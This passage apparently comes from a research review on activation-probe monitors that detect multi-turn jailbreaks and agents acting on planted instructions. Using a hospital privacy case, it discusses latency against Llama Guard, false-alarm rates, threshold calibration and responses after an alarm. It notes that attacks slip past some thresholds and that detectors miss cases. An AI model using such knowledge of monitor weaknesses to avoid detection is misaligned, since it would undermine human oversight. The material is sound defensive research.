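Some of Llama Guard's figures look too low. Its 12 billion parameters would take up 6 GB even at 4 bits each, so the reported 1.93 GB can't cover the whole model. At two operations per parameter, 2.67 trillion operations are enough for only about 110 tokens, fewer than the directive alone contains. The probe's advantage in computation may therefore be even larger. However, guard models can run much faster than this one did. Sadhu and colleagues measured 31.9 ms per case for the older Llama Guard 3, on different inputs.

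Users would notice much less of a difference between the probe and Llama Guard, because writing the reply takes most of the time. An average reply took 6.031 seconds with or without the probe, and about 6% longer with Llama Guard.

With a larger model as the agent, the probe took longer than Llama Guard to block a request, because the agent has to process the message before the probe has an activation to read. Llama Guard is a smaller model and can reject the message before the agent starts. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the agent, the probe was faster on single messages (90 ms against 497 ms). Even with the larger agent, Llama Guard would save time overall only if it blocked more than about 82% of requests. An operator should be able to shorten the probe's delay by stopping the model at the layer the probe reads.

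Copying the activations out of a running model also seems to add little delay. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found no measurable delay for single requests to a 7-billion-parameter agent, and a delay of 0.067% for batches of eight. The delay stays this small only if the activations are saved while the agent runs. Sadhu and colleagues point out that scoring a text the model hasn't already processed takes an extra run of the model.

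Das and Fioretto write in their text that training the firewalls took 4.08 million times as much computation as training the multi-turn probe, but their table gives a ratio of 270,000. The larger number is the table's ratio for the sparse autoencoder probe, so they probably copied the wrong figure.

Probes that read every token can be expensive to train on long inputs, because the training system has to store and move an activation for each token. Kramár and colleagues found that training on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A last-token probe mostly avoids this expense because it needs only one activation per input.

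### False alarms over a conversation

With computation this cheap, false alarms are likely to be the larger cost. Suppose the probe wrongly flags a benign turn with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a false positive rate of 1% and 20 turns, this is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

Errors within one conversation are usually correlated, which makes the rate per conversation lower than it would be if they were independent. Gao notes that without assuming independence, the rate can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$, or 1% to 20% in this example. It is 1% if the probe flags every turn of a few conversations and none of the others, and 20% only if no conversation gets more than one flag.

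Raghav found that false positives clustered somewhat within conversations. At a false positive rate of 5% per call, independent errors would have flagged about 69% of the conversations where the agent kept refusing, but the actual share was 59%.

Cumulative drift should make false flags cluster more, because each turn's total includes the previous turn's. In one of Das and Fioretto's tests, a single benign conversation stayed flagged for its first eight to ten turns. If those were the only false flags in the 400 benign test turns, the rate per turn was 2% to 2.5%. Independent errors at that rate would put at least one false flag in 33% to 40% of conversations, but only one of the 20 had any.

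An operator that acts on the first flag should measure false alarms per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar measure, defining the false alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step.

### When attacks are rare

If attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of benign conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign conversations. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

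In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

If the 1% were a rate per turn and errors were independent over 20 turns, $F$ would be about 18% and only one alarm in 190 would be real.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied false alarms from detectors that look for attacks in records of agents' tool use. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which only about 15 would be real.

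That detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of those designed to resemble attacks. At the same attack rate, the share of alarms that were real ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of benign sessions. In a hospital, benign sessions that resemble attacks would include doctors asking for a family history they are allowed to have, so a threshold that works for insurance calls could raise too many false alarms there.

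### Setting the threshold

For half the alarms to be real in the example with one attack in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% per conversation. The operator would also need enough benign conversations to show that a threshold achieves this. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign cases for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$:

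$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Benign conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.095% | about 3,150 |

With the minimum number of benign examples, the threshold must be at least as high as the highest benign score in the sample, which may leave few attacks above it.

The guarantee also assumes that future callers resemble those in the sample. Gao tested this with a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. A threshold certified for a false positive rate of 10% flagged 18.7% of harmless test cases. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at its 5% threshold, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Gao grouped ten attempts at a task into one case, so these rates don't apply directly to a single conversation.

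The sample must also be separate from the training data. Raghav set a threshold on training conversations so that it would interrupt about one in 20, but it interrupted 29% of the test conversations in which the agent kept refusing.

Das and Fioretto compared a threshold chosen by cross-validation with a threshold of zero, which flags any conversation whose cumulative drift is positive. They used the multi-turn probes trained on CMPL attacks and tested on Crescendo and GOAT. With the cross-validated threshold, the probe for GPT-OSS 20B took up to seven turns to catch all the attacks. With a threshold of zero, the probes caught every attack within five turns, though one benign conversation stayed flagged for longer. Das and Fioretto conclude that zero is the more generally usable threshold. This is reasonable if missed attacks are the main worry, but a hospital with mostly honest callers should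 set its threshold using its own benign traffic.

### What to do after an alarm

Das and Fioretto's system refuses as soon as an alarm is raised, which is the fastest response and prevents the leak if the alarm is real. But after a false alarm, an honest claims handler may get several refusals in a row, because the drift carries over to later turns.

The system could instead have a text model check the flagged request. If the probe escalates 5% of turns to a guard model that takes 379 ms, the average delay is about 19 ms per turn. Nearly all of this delay comes from benign traffic. *StepShield* (2026) tested a cascade that used simple rules to decide which of an agent's steps to send to a language model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps escalated rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

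Anthropic's systems for blocking jailbreaks are the best evidence that activation monitoring can work at scale. The text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead runs a linear probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Its compute overhead was 3.5%, measured relative to the previous generation.

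When a fast detector screens requests before a slower one, it needs a low threshold for flagging them because nothing else checks the requests it lets through. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a small language model that screened requests before a much slower guard system. The median response time fell from 14.14 seconds to 0.18, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 94.5% to 58%.

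Raghav suggests using two thresholds, a low one for sending a request to review and a high one for stopping the agent.

A person could review the alarms if there were few enough. With 10,000 conversations a day and the rates in the example above, the detector would raise about 109 alarms a day, of which nine or ten would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about nine hours, and flagged callers would have to wait for the review before getting an answer. Reviewing conversations after they end avoids the wait but can't prevent a leak. The reviewer also becomes a new recipient of the patient's information, so the hospital would need to make sure that this flow is appropriate.

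Withholding only the protected item may be the least disruptive response. The system could remove the family history from the agent's input, rerun the agent on the shortened input and continue with the claim. It would also have to remove any earlier replies that hinted at the family history. A single probe for the whole directive can't identify which item to remove, but a separate probe for each attribute might.

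If the file has clearly labelled fields and the system knows the caller's role, it may be simpler to withhold the forbidden items from the agent. The agent then can't reveal them, so the operator has much less need for a detector. A detector is more useful when private facts are scattered through free-text notes, or when the agent needs a protected fact to do its job.

Neither Gao nor Das and Fioretto measured the cost of human review or the harm of wrongly blocking a user, so it's hard to compare these responses. For a hospital, checking with a text model and then withholding the item seems better than refusing immediately, provided the check is accurate enough.

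### One probe per directive

An operator with several directives will probably need several probes, because the insurance and scheduling probes had nearly unrelated directions. Das and Fioretto also suggest using separate probes for different kinds of attack and running only those relevant to the current context.

A hundred probes would take about a million operations per turn, a tiny fraction of what the model performs for one token. The obstacle is the work of setting them up. Each probe needs its own labelled examples, threshold and tests, and the operator has to redo this work when the model changes.

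False alarms add up across probes as well. If ten probes each flag 1% of benign conversations independently, together they flag about 9.6%. Running only the probe for the caller's role would avoid most of this increase.

Attribute probes would make the rules easier to change. If the hospital decided that insurers could see a certain diagnosis, it could update the permission table without retraining the probe for that diagnosis. A probe trained on the whole directive would need new labels.

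### Who can run a probe

An operator needs access to the model's internals to run a probe. A hospital that runs an open model on its own hardware has this access. Das and Fioretto ran their experiments on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, so a large organisation could afford the hardware.

Companies can also use probes on their own closed models. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. Anthropic's system likewise reads the activations of the model it protects.

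A hospital that uses a closed model through a standard API usually receives only text, not the model's activations. The provider would therefore have to run the probe and support a privacy directive specific to that hospital. Training the probe could also require the hospital to share labelled conversations, so it would have to invent patients or have grounds for sending real records to the provider.

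Without the provider's help, the hospital could train a text-level classifier, which performed nearly as well as the probe in Raghav's tests. Fomin's alternative is to read the activations of a second, open model, but this would eliminate most of the probe's cost advantage.
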